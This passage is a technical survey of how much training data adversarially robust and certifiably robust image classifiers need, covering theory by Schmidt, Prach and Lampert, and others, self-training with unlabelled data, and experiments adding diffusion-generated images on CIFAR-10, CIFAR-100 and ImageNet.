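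A simple learner flips the sign of every example from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose d = 3,072 and σ = 5. With one training example, each weight is the true coordinate of θ plus noise about five times as large. The ordinary error is only about 1.5%, because the noise mostly cancels in a sum over 3,072 coordinates while the contributions of θ add up.

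An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights by shifting every coordinate against its weight. The noise makes these weights large. After one example, their average absolute value is about 4.07, so an attacker with ε = 0.25 removes about 1.02 per coordinate. This roughly cancels the class centre's contribution of about 1 per coordinate, so the robust error is about one half. With five examples, the average absolute weight falls to 1.95, the attacker removes 0.49 per coordinate, and the robust error falls to about 1%. A classifier that uses θ as its weights almost never fails under this attack.

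The gap grows with the dimension d. If d is 10,000 times as large and σ is 50, one example still gives an ordinary error of about 1.3%, but a robust error of 1% takes about 130 examples. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), as in this comparison, and proved that averaging then needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d.

They also proved that no other algorithm can do much better. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ has coordinates of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). If no coordinate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every input of one class and add it to every input of the other. As far as the learner can tell, both classes then have the same distribution, so it can only guess. In the larger case, every algorithm trained on four examples has an average robust error of at least 49%. In general, the robust error stays near one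 half until n is on the order of ε²√d/log d.

The gap depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all −1 or 1, with each coordinate slightly more likely to match the pattern of its class. As before, one example suffices for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to −1 or 1 undoes any perturbation with ε below 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. A rounding layer also greatly reduced the number of examples that networks needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

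### Filling the gap with unlabelled examples

In the bell-curve model, most of the additional examples don't need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in this model, self-training achieves high robust accuracy with only as many labels as ordinary learning needs. In self-training, a classifier trained on a few labelled examples predicts labels for many unlabelled ones, and a second classifier learns from those predictions. Self-training needs more examples in total than learning from fully labelled data, but only by a constant factor.

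Self-training works because the guessed labels do not have to be very accurate. If a third of them are wrong, they cancel half of the correct ones, and the signal in the average falls to a third. Using about nine times as many examples reduces the noise to a third as well, provided the mistakes are unrelated to the noise. Irrelevant examples also weaken the signal. If half of the unlabelled inputs belong to neither class, self-training needs twice as many relevant examples, or four times as many examples in total.

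Carmon and colleagues tested self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was taken from. With randomized smoothing, the additional images raised certified robust accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. For instance, it rose from 58.6% to 63.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and ordinary accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. The first 100,000 images provided about half of the gain.

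Training with only 8,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and all the additional images gave higher certified accuracy than training with all the labels and no additional images. This result somewhat understates how many labels the method needs, because a classifier trained on labelled images had selected the additional ones.

SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, which allows a direct comparison between real and guessed labels. Adversarial training on the 73,000 main images gave a robust accuracy of 75.3% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Adding the extra images raised it to 86.0% with guessed labels and 86.4% with real ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images provided over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) independently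 reached a similar theoretical result for the bell-curve model.

Unlabelled data help more in some settings than in others. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, studied learners that must choose a classifier from a fixed family. Such a learner can use labelled examples to measure how often a classifier is wrong, and unlabelled examples to measure how often inputs lie close to its boundary. If some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, the learner can look for one with no errors and no inputs near its boundary. Otherwise, the learner also needs to know how often the misclassified inputs are also the ones near the boundary. If 5% of inputs are misclassified and 10% lie near the boundary, the robust error could be anywhere from 10% to 15%. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that knowing both rates exactly for every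 classifier is not always enough to find the most robust one.

### The "no free robustness" theorem

In the bell-curve model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert constructed tasks in which it grows exponentially with the dimension. For a training set of n examples, their tasks have ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 dimensions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10's (n = 50,000), that is only 23 dimensions.

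Each input has 22 large features, which are independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The label is an arbitrary function of these features, so it must be specified separately for each of the 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations. One more feature, which is tiny, also encodes the label, for example as −0.01 for one class and 0.01 for the other.

A classifier can be accurate just by using the sign of the last feature, which always gives the right label. A perfectly robust classifier also exists for any ℓ2 radius below 1. It rounds each of the 22 large features to −1 or 1, which removes the perturbation, and then looks up the label for that combination.

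The learner does not have the full list of labels. An attacker can set the last feature to zero with a perturbation of 0.01, so the classifier must rely on the large features. But 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the learner has only a 50% chance of guessing the label of each of the others. Averaged over all the tasks, the robust accuracy of any learner is therefore at most 50.6%. The theorem states the limit as 51% for any n.

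This failure comes from poor coverage, because the training set contains no example near most new inputs. Poor separation cannot explain it, since inputs with different labels differ in at least one large feature and so are at least 2 apart, which is twice the limit on the radius. Unlabelled examples would be as useful as labelled ones here, because the last feature reveals their labels, but covering 90% of the combinations would take about 9.7 million examples.

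The theorem shows that the available data can be too little to learn a robust classifier, even when one exists and ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve. It does not imply that robust classifiers for photographs need this much data, because the result depends on averaging over every possible labelling, and almost all labellings have no pattern. If the label were the majority sign of the 22 large features, a learner that looks for simple rules could find that rule from far fewer examples.

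Prach and Lampert also proved an upper bound on the number of examples needed. Suppose all inputs lie in the unit cube in d dimensions and some classifier is perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ radius of δ. Then

37⌈1/δ⌉^d

examples are enough for an average robust accuracy of 99% at radius δ/2. The learner simply gives each input the label of the nearest training example.

The proof divides the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides at most δ long. If a test input shares a box with a training example, the two are at most δ apart and have the same label, because examples of different classes are at least 2δ apart. A perturbation of up to δ/2 leaves the input within 1.5δ of that training example and at least 1.5δ from every example of another class, so the prediction stays correct. With 37 times as many training examples as boxes, on average at most 1% of test inputs fall into boxes without a training example.

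For δ = 0.25, the bound is 2,368 examples in three dimensions but about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ in 23 dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images and δ = 8/255, the bound has more than 4,600 digits. Prach and Lampert used the distances between the images to estimate an effective dimension of only about 28. Even in 28 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest training image takes about 270 million times as many images. They estimated that a typical distance of about 1 would require at least 10³¹ images.

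### Why the worst case shows no gap

Two papers from 2026 independently proved that robust learning takes essentially no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case. They measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family makes no errors, ordinary learning needs on the order of v/η examples in the worst case to achieve an error of η. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) showed that the same order of examples is enough for a robust error of η under any kind of perturbation, if some classifier in the family is perfectly robust.

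These results are consistent with the earlier gaps because those gaps concern particular distributions. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the worst case requires on the order of d examples with or without an attacker. In the bell-curve model, ordinary learning needs far fewer examples than this worst case, but the reduction is smaller for robust learning. In the tasks of Prach and Lampert, a family that contains a robust classifier for every task must be able to label all 4.2 million combinations arbitrarily, so its VC dimension is at least 4.2 million. The accurate but non-robust classifier does not require such a family.

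The learning method also matters. Adversarial training selects a single classifier that fits the training examples under attack, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved earlier that this approach can fail even for a family with a VC dimension of 1. Both new methods train many classifiers on random subsets of the examples and take a majority vote. A single classifier may have a weak spot near almost every new input, but classifiers trained on different subsets can have weak spots in different places. To defeat the vote, an attacker must find one perturbed input that fools at least half of them.

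Hanneke and Shaeiri prove their result by leaving out one training example at a time and testing the vote on it. If the vote fails at some perturbed version of the example, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong there. Every classifier trained with the example is correct there, so a classifier's mistakes show which examples were left out of its training. A family of classifiers with VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of patterns of mistakes, so the vote fails on at most 60v of the examples, however large the training set is.

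The vote in Montasser's method may need a number of classifiers that grows exponentially with v, which can be a serious obstacle. He proved that for some families, no method that relies on such training runs can use fewer. Requiring robustness to all but a small share of perturbations can also reduce the number of examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes families of classifiers for which this weaker requirement takes no more examples than ordinary learning. Meeting it isn't enough for a certificate, which must cover every perturbation.

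### Certified accuracy and the size of the training set

To measure how the number of training images affects certified robust accuracy, Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The networks had a Lipschitz constant of 1 and were certified at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Whenever they halved the number of images, they doubled the number of training passes to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

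With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was about 62%. If the trend continued, reaching 80% would require between 400,000 and 800,000 images, but it cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On MNIST, certified accuracy levelled off as it approached the maximum. On CIFAR-100, it rose slowly at first because the smallest subsets left the networks near chance level. Training longer on the same CIFAR-10 images helped much less than adding images, and its benefit soon levelled off.

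Prach and Lampert suggest an explanation for the steady gain from each doubling of the training set. Suppose the prediction for a test image depends on its few nearest training images. The chance that the n-th training image is among them is proportional to 1/n, so the expected number of changes to this group grows with the logarithm of n. If each change helped about equally, certified accuracy would rise by a similar amount with each doubling. This is only a heuristic, but they also found that networks did better on average on test images that had a close training image.

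The network design made surprisingly little difference. After long training, fully connected networks reached about the same certified accuracy as convolutional ones, even though only the convolutional design takes into account which pixels are neighbours.

### Directions that help only ordinary accuracy

The tasks in the "no free robustness" theorem have large features that are hard to learn from and a tiny feature that is useful but fragile. To look for something similar in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert split the images into their 3,072 principal components, numbered from most variation to least. They trained networks on images that contained only some of the components.

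| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy, standard network | Certified test accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The components after the first 512 contain only about 2% of the variance, yet they allow an ordinary accuracy of 85%, while their certified accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. Together, these components have a typical length of about 2, much larger than a perturbation of 0.141, but that length is spread over 2,560 directions, with an average standard deviation of only about 0.04 in each. An attacker can therefore easily overwhelm the signal in a few useful directions by concentrating the perturbation on them.

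The first 16 components vary so much that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without altered copies of the images reached a certified accuracy of 97% on its training images but generalized poorly. Adding the fragile components raises ordinary accuracy from 43% to 86% but certified accuracy only from 31% to 35%.

CIFAR-10 is less extreme than the theorem's tasks, because components 17 to 512 support both ordinary and certified accuracy. Adding these components, which contain about a quarter of the variance, to the first 16 raises certified accuracy from 31% to 61%, close to the result for complete images. CIFAR-10 therefore has robust features that generalize, but networks trained on 50,000 images do not learn to use them well enough for certified accuracy to match ordinary accuracy.

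### Robust fits that do not generalize

A 1-Lipschitz network can be flexible enough to fit its training images robustly and still have low certified accuracy on test images. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes without altered copies of the images. It reached nearly perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual test radius. Its certified accuracy on the test images was far lower at every radius.

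The low test results therefore come from poor generalization, not from limits in flexibility or certification. A network robust on all possible photographs might still need to be larger, because it would have to fit many more images.

The layer restrictions do not prevent good generalization either. Prach and Lampert trained a single 1-Lipschitz design with two settings of the same loss function. Neither setting did well on both measures, as one gave 93.2% ordinary accuracy and no certified accuracy, while the other gave 76.8% ordinary and 61.7% certified accuracy.

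Adversarial training shows a similar gap. In an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, a network correctly classified almost all CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that continued adversarial training can even lead to robust overfitting, where robustness on new images declines while the robust loss on the training images keeps falling.

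### When more examples hurt

More training examples can lower the ordinary accuracy of a robustly trained classifier. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved this for linear classifiers and two normally distributed classes, using a loss that falls as the score of the correct class rises. If the ℓ∞ perturbation radius is small compared with the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them, more examples always reduce the loss on unperturbed inputs. If the radius is slightly smaller than that distance, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again as examples are added. At larger radii, the loss rises once the training set exceeds a certain size.

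A case with one coordinate shows why robust learning needs more examples. Suppose the class centres are at −1 and 1, the noise has standard deviation 2, and an attacker can shift the coordinate by up to ε = 1.2. The learner estimates how far the centres are from the midpoint and ignores the coordinate if the estimate is below 1.2, because the attacker could then cancel the difference between the classes. With four examples, the estimate exceeds 1.2 by chance about 42% of the time, and the learner keeps a coordinate that helps only on unperturbed inputs. This happens 16% of the time with 100 examples and almost never with 1,000.

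The additional examples thus correctly teach the learner that the coordinate is not robust. In this example, every increase in training set size lowers the learner's average loss under attack, even though its loss on unperturbed inputs rises. More training data can therefore reduce ordinary accuracy at large perturbation radii, but this result gives no reason to expect certified accuracy to fall as training sets grow.

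### Number and variety

The experiments with CIFAR-10 subsets cannot separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of their variety, because a random half of the training set has fewer images and also leaves out some poses, backgrounds and kinds of object. Theory suggests that variety matters more than number in some tasks. In the construction by Prach and Lampert, a second example with the same 22 large features does not help, so only the number of different combinations of these features matters.

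Some indirect evidence for images comes from Carmon and colleagues, who tried two methods of creating many altered versions of each training image. One covered part of the image, and the other applied a learned mixture of changes such as rotations and colour shifts. Both methods considerably improved ordinary accuracy but essentially did not improve robustness when added to training on the labelled images alone. The 500,000 additional photographs did improve robustness, but besides differing from the altered versions in variety, they showed new objects and came with guessed labels.

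A direct test would fix the number of training images and change only how many distinct objects they show. For example, one set could contain one photograph each of 50,000 objects, and another ten photographs each of 5,000 objects. If certified accuracy depended mainly on the number of images, the two sets would give similar results.

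## What more varied and generated training data add

Several recent certified models are trained on extra images from a diffusion model, a program that has learned to recover real photographs after noise is added to them. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a clean image remains. Its builders can request a particular class, such as "cat", and use that class as the image's label.

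*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino et al., 2023) trained a separate diffusion model on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. It then used an ordinary classifier to score each generated image by the probability the classifier assigned to the requested class, and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre et al., 2023) did not filter its generated images. Each training pass used 70% generated and 30% real images, the best mixture in a preliminary experiment.

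### What a generator can and cannot add

A cropped or flipped photograph of a cat still shows the same cat in the same pose. A generator can produce a cat that is in no training photograph, with a pose learned from some pictures and a background learned from others. This may explain why the altered copies that Carmon and colleagues made added almost no robustness, while new photographs improved it.

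A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 learns about cats only from CIFAR-10's photographs. It can only fill the gaps between them, using the assumptions about images built into its design. The "no free robustness" theorem shows how this can fail, and it covers every learning method, including one that first trains a generator. In the theorem's tasks, a generator could produce new combinations of the large features but could do no better than chance on the tiny feature that determines the label, so about half of the new combinations would get the wrong label. Photographs follow more regular patterns than these tasks, so a generator may fill many gaps correctly.

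A filter can bring in information from outside the training set. Hu and colleagues filtered with a classifier that had learned its features from 940 million other images, and they retrained only its last layer on each dataset. Their results therefore don't show how much robustness is possible with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images alone. The experiments of Altstidl and colleagues test this more cleanly, because their generator used only those images and no classifier selected its output.

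By one measure, even a million genuinely new images would improve coverage only slightly. Prach and Lampert argue that the typical distance from a test image to the nearest of n training images is proportional to n^(−1/k), where k is the effective dimension of the data. If k is 28, their estimate for CIFAR-10, adding a million images to the original 50,000 shortens this distance by about 10%, and adding ten million shortens it by about 17%.

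### First results with generated images

Altstidl and colleagues retrained four existing network designs, all of which certify by limiting the Lipschitz constant. The table compares each design's best certified accuracy with and without generated images. The radius is 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance for the first two designs and 36/255 in ℓ2 distance for the others.

| Dataset | Design | Without generated images | With generated images | Number generated | Gain in points |
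|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞-distance network | 34.25% | 37.53% | 1 million | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SortNet | 39.72% | 41.78% | 10 million | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloroNet | 65.21% | 68.12% | 5 million | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LOT | 64.53% | 69.05% | 5 million | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞-distance network | 9.36% | 10.47% | 10 million | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SortNet | 9.20% | 17.28% | 1 million | 8.1 |
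| CIFAR-100 | GloroNet | 36.41% | 38.90% | 10 million | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LOT | 32.92% | 36.56% | 5 million | 3.6 |

The 8.1-point gain for SortNet on CIFAR-100 probably overstates the benefit of generated images, because these networks were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units to discourage memorizing. On CIFAR-10, removing dropout lowered SortNet's certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44% without generated images but raised it slightly with them. The generated images thus partly substituted for dropout, and a CIFAR-100 baseline with dropout might have been stronger.

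Altstidl and colleagues found that the gap between a network's training and test accuracy was a good predictor of how much generated images would help it. One would expect this if the extra images mainly improve generalization. A network that cannot fit its training images robustly, or whose certificates are too loose, has less to gain from more images.

Longer training also helped more with generated images. Increasing the number of passes from 200 to 600 raised the certified accuracy of a medium-sized LOT network by 0.3 points when it trained on the original photographs alone, but by 1.7 points when the training data included 5 million generated images.

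### Larger gains in later models

On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 78.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, up from 70.0% for an earlier network that also trained on generated images. They improved both the network's layers and the images, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The LipNeXt paper provides a better comparison, listing 69.8% for a network of the same family and size trained without generated images. This 8.3-point difference suggests that the images produced most of the improvement, although the two networks may have differed in other training settings. According to Prach and Lampert, Hu and colleagues generated 1 million images in the style of CIFAR-10.

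Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced a network called BRONet in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. The next table gives the certified accuracy of BRONet and a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network, as listed in the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues. Each cell shows the result without generated images, then the result with them. LipNeXt used the images generated for the 2023 recipe.

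| Dataset | Network | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 72/255 | ℓ2 radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 70.6% to 78.3% | 57.2% to 67.4% | 42.5% to 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 73.2% to 79.2% | 58.8% to 68.0% | 43.3% to 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 40.2% to 49.1% | 29.1% to 37.7% | 20.3% to 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 44.1% to 51.2% | 31.9% to 38.5% | 22.2% to 27.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the gains grow with the radius and reach 12 points at 108/255. Higher ordinary accuracy explains only part of the gain. LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, but the share of correctly classified images that were certified at 108/255 rose from 51% to 62%. The generated images therefore also moved the decision boundary farther from many test images that the network already classified correctly.

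The choice of network layers mattered less than the additional images. The LipNeXt paper lists seven other ways of building the layers, all in networks with 59 to 83 million parameters trained on generated images. Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

### Larger models and more data

As LipNeXt networks grew, their ordinary accuracy on the original CIFAR images rose, but their certified accuracy eventually fell, first at the larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to robust overfitting on a small dataset. On CIFAR-10, increasing the parameters from 64 to 256 million raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

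With generated images added to the training data, doubling the parameters again to 512 million improved every result. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.2% to 81.7% at 36/255 and from 54.9% to 55.8% at 108/255, and ordinary accuracy reached 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 51.2% to 55.2%. The law of robustness sets a minimum size for a smooth fit to noisy labels, but these networks could not benefit from being larger until they were trained on more images.

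ImageNet contains far more photographs than CIFAR-10, and enlarging the network kept improving results there without generated images. On a random subset of 400 classes, Hu and colleagues quadrupled the width of a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096, which gave it about 16 times as many parameters. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%. Greater depth helped up to 64 layers, but doubling it to 128 lowered certified accuracy from 26.9% to 26.8%. Among networks with one billion parameters, the one with 32 layers gave the best result.

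Generated images can partly replace additional parameters. They raised the certified accuracy of BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, from 37.6% to 40.7% at 36/255 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Without generated images, LipNeXt reached 40.3% with one billion parameters and 41.2% with two billion. Hu and colleagues did not report an ImageNet result for LipNeXt with generated images, so the combined gain from larger networks and generated images is unknown.

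### How far the gains can continue

In their review of Lipschitz-based certification, Brau and colleagues report that generated images have added up to 8 points of certified accuracy. They describe certified accuracy as growing logarithmically with the amount of data, based on Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the real CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points. They conclude that adding data is effective but probably cannot be scaled indefinitely.

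Generated images have added much less than this trend would predict. Going from 50,000 images to 1.05 million is about 4.4 doublings, which would add 22 points. The best LOT network gained 4.5 points, and the 2023 recipe's network gained about 8. If the trend for real photographs continued past 50,000, the same gains would take only about 40,000 to 110,000 more photographs. This conversion is rough because it compares different networks and extends the trend beyond the range Prach and Lampert measured.

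Low image quality is probably not the whole explanation. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 real photographs, about 3.5 doublings of the training data, and certified accuracy rose by only about 5 points, though they used a different certification method and radius.

Prach and Lampert also trained on up to a million generated images. Certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. They suggest that lower image quality may be part of the reason. The estimated robust accuracy of randomized smoothing scaled very well over the same range. Because they made 3,000 passes over the training data at every dataset size, training on larger datasets also used more compute. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the additional images.

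Adversarial training has used far more generated data, though without certificates. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law, which predicts robust accuracy from the amount of computing and data. Brau and colleagues report that the best model on CIFAR-10 used 300 million distinct generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% robust accuracy. The law predicts a plateau at about 90%, and reaching it would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

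This forecast assumes current techniques, and better training methods could change it. It also concerns accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, so it doesn't predict certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius. But it suggests that closing the remaining gap by generating more images of the same kind would take a lot of resources, even when no proof of robustness is required.

### Variety at a fixed number of images

Altstidl and colleagues kept the amount of training the same while changing the number of distinct generated images. Each pass used 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images, whether the generated set contained 1, 5 or 10 million. A network therefore processed 21 million generated images in 600 passes, counting repeats. It processed each one about 21 times with a set of 1 million and about twice with a set of 10 million.

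They ran this comparison for 21 combinations of network design, size and training length at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The averages over all 21 are as follows.

| Distinct generated images | Average certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| 1 million | 67.1% |
| 5 million | 67.2% |
| 10 million | 67.2% |

Replacing most repetitions of the real photographs with a million generated images added almost 3 points, even though the networks processed no more images in total. Increasing the number of distinct images tenfold then added only 0.1 points. The experiment does not show whether a million images already contained most of the variety the generator could produce or whether these networks could not make use of more. The results for the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt network show that a larger network can benefit more from generated images, but these comparisons did not vary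 the number of generated images used to train it.

The best mixture also suggests that a generated image is less useful than a real one. With 30% real images and a set of 1 million generated images, each real image appears almost nine times as often as each generated one. If generated images were as informative as new real images, one might expect a mixture that repeated the existing real images far less to do better.

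The comparisons by Altstidl and colleagues and by Prach and Lampert provide little evidence about variety itself, because they vary the number of distinct images without testing how different the images are from one another at a fixed number. By that measure, a million images of cats in similar poses would count the same as a million in many different poses.

Image quality is a separate property. Hu and colleagues chose a generator with a lower (better) FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Its FID on CIFAR-10 was 1.79, compared with 3.27 for the generator behind the earlier network. They report that their changes to the generated data improved performance further, but their final result combines the new generator with filtering and new layers, so it does not show how much each contributed.

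Filtering could improve the labels but reduce variety. An image with a low score may be badly generated, or it may show a valid but unusual cat that lies close to the boundary with dogs. Removing badly generated images helps training, but images near the boundary are often the most useful for training a robust classifier. Earlier work on adversarial training had kept the 20% of images that a classifier labelled most confidently. Altstidl and colleagues instead chose their 1 million images at random from the 5 million, to avoid any bias from such a selection.

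A generator can also balance classes of unequal size. Theory suggests that this protects the rare class but may lower overall robustness. In the earlier example of two bell curves with m = 1.5 and σ = ε = 1, one class made up 90% of the inputs, and the most robust classifier misclassified 76% of the rare class even without an attack. If generated examples make the classes equally common in training, the best boundary returns to the midpoint and this error falls to 6.7%. But if the rare class still makes up 10% of the inputs during use, the overall robust error rises from about 10% to 31%.

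### Chance differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ because a number called the seed determines their random starting weights and the random order of the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They tried to certify 100 test images per network with α,β-CROWN, a leading program that combines bound propagation with a search over cases.

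At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the average share of certified images was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across seeds. The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also trained ten networks to detect frost in photographs of the Martian surface. For these networks, the standard deviation of the certified share ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

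Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, including the 2023 recipe, the BRONet and LipNeXt papers, and a 2024 paper by Altstidl and colleagues. The largest of these gains was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements are unconvincing because they are smaller than the variation between seeds.

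That conclusion is too strong for networks trained to be certifiable. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, verified them afterwards, and chose radii at which certification is just beginning to fail. On MNIST, the average certified share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so changing the radius a network can withstand by about 0.001 (14%) would move the result by 29 points. For the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy falls much more slowly as the radius grows, and a 14% change around 36/255 would move it by only about 2 points.

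The number of test images also matters. With 100 images and a certified share near 60%, chance can produce a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points even if every network has the same underlying robustness. This could account for much of the variation on the Mars images at most radii, but not for the 28.9 points on MNIST. Tests on CIFAR-10 use 10,000 images, which reduces the figure to about 0.5 points.

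The results of Altstidl and colleagues give some idea of how much results vary in certified training. Their nine LOT networks without generated images differed in size and training length, yet their certified accuracies all lay between 63.4% and 64.5%, so chance probably doesn't often change the result by several points. Adding generated images improved certified accuracy at the ℓ2 radius in all 63 comparisons, by between 1.6 and 5.0 points, so a few lucky seeds are unlikely to explain the gains. But the 0.1-point difference between 1 million and 10 million images is too small to interpret, as is the 0.2-point range among the best three layer designs in the LipNeXt comparison.

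### Images from another domain

Choosing the best seed on one set of test images may not help on another. Le and Cao split each set of 100 images in half and compared how many images each network could certify in the two halves. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97 at every radius. On the Mars images, it was as low as 0.31, but with only 50 images per half, chance could hide a real difference between networks. Both halves came from the same collection, so this test is milder than a change of domain, such as from photographs to drawings.

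Generated images in the style of CIFAR-10 add variety within one domain. They may show new cats and backgrounds, but at the same size and in the same general style as the originals. All the certified results above for models trained with generated images come from test images in the same collections as the real training images, so they give no evidence that the gains carry over to a different camera or kind of picture.

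A certificate remains valid in a new domain because the proof does not depend on where the input came from. However, the accuracy of the predictions and the size of the certified radii can change. If a network makes confident mistakes in the new domain, wrong labels can have large certified radii.

If a network's Lipschitz constant is 1, moving an input by an ℓ2 distance s shrinks its certified radius by at most s. For example, an image with a certified radius of 0.24 still has a radius of at least 0.14 after being moved by a distance of 0.1.

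This guarantee covers only very small changes of domain. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 255 moves the image by about 0.22, which could use up almost all of the radius of 0.24. Brightening it by two levels moves it by 0.43, and the original certificate no longer guarantees the same prediction. The network may still classify the brighter image correctly and certify it anew, but finding out how often this happens requires a test on labelled images from the new domain.
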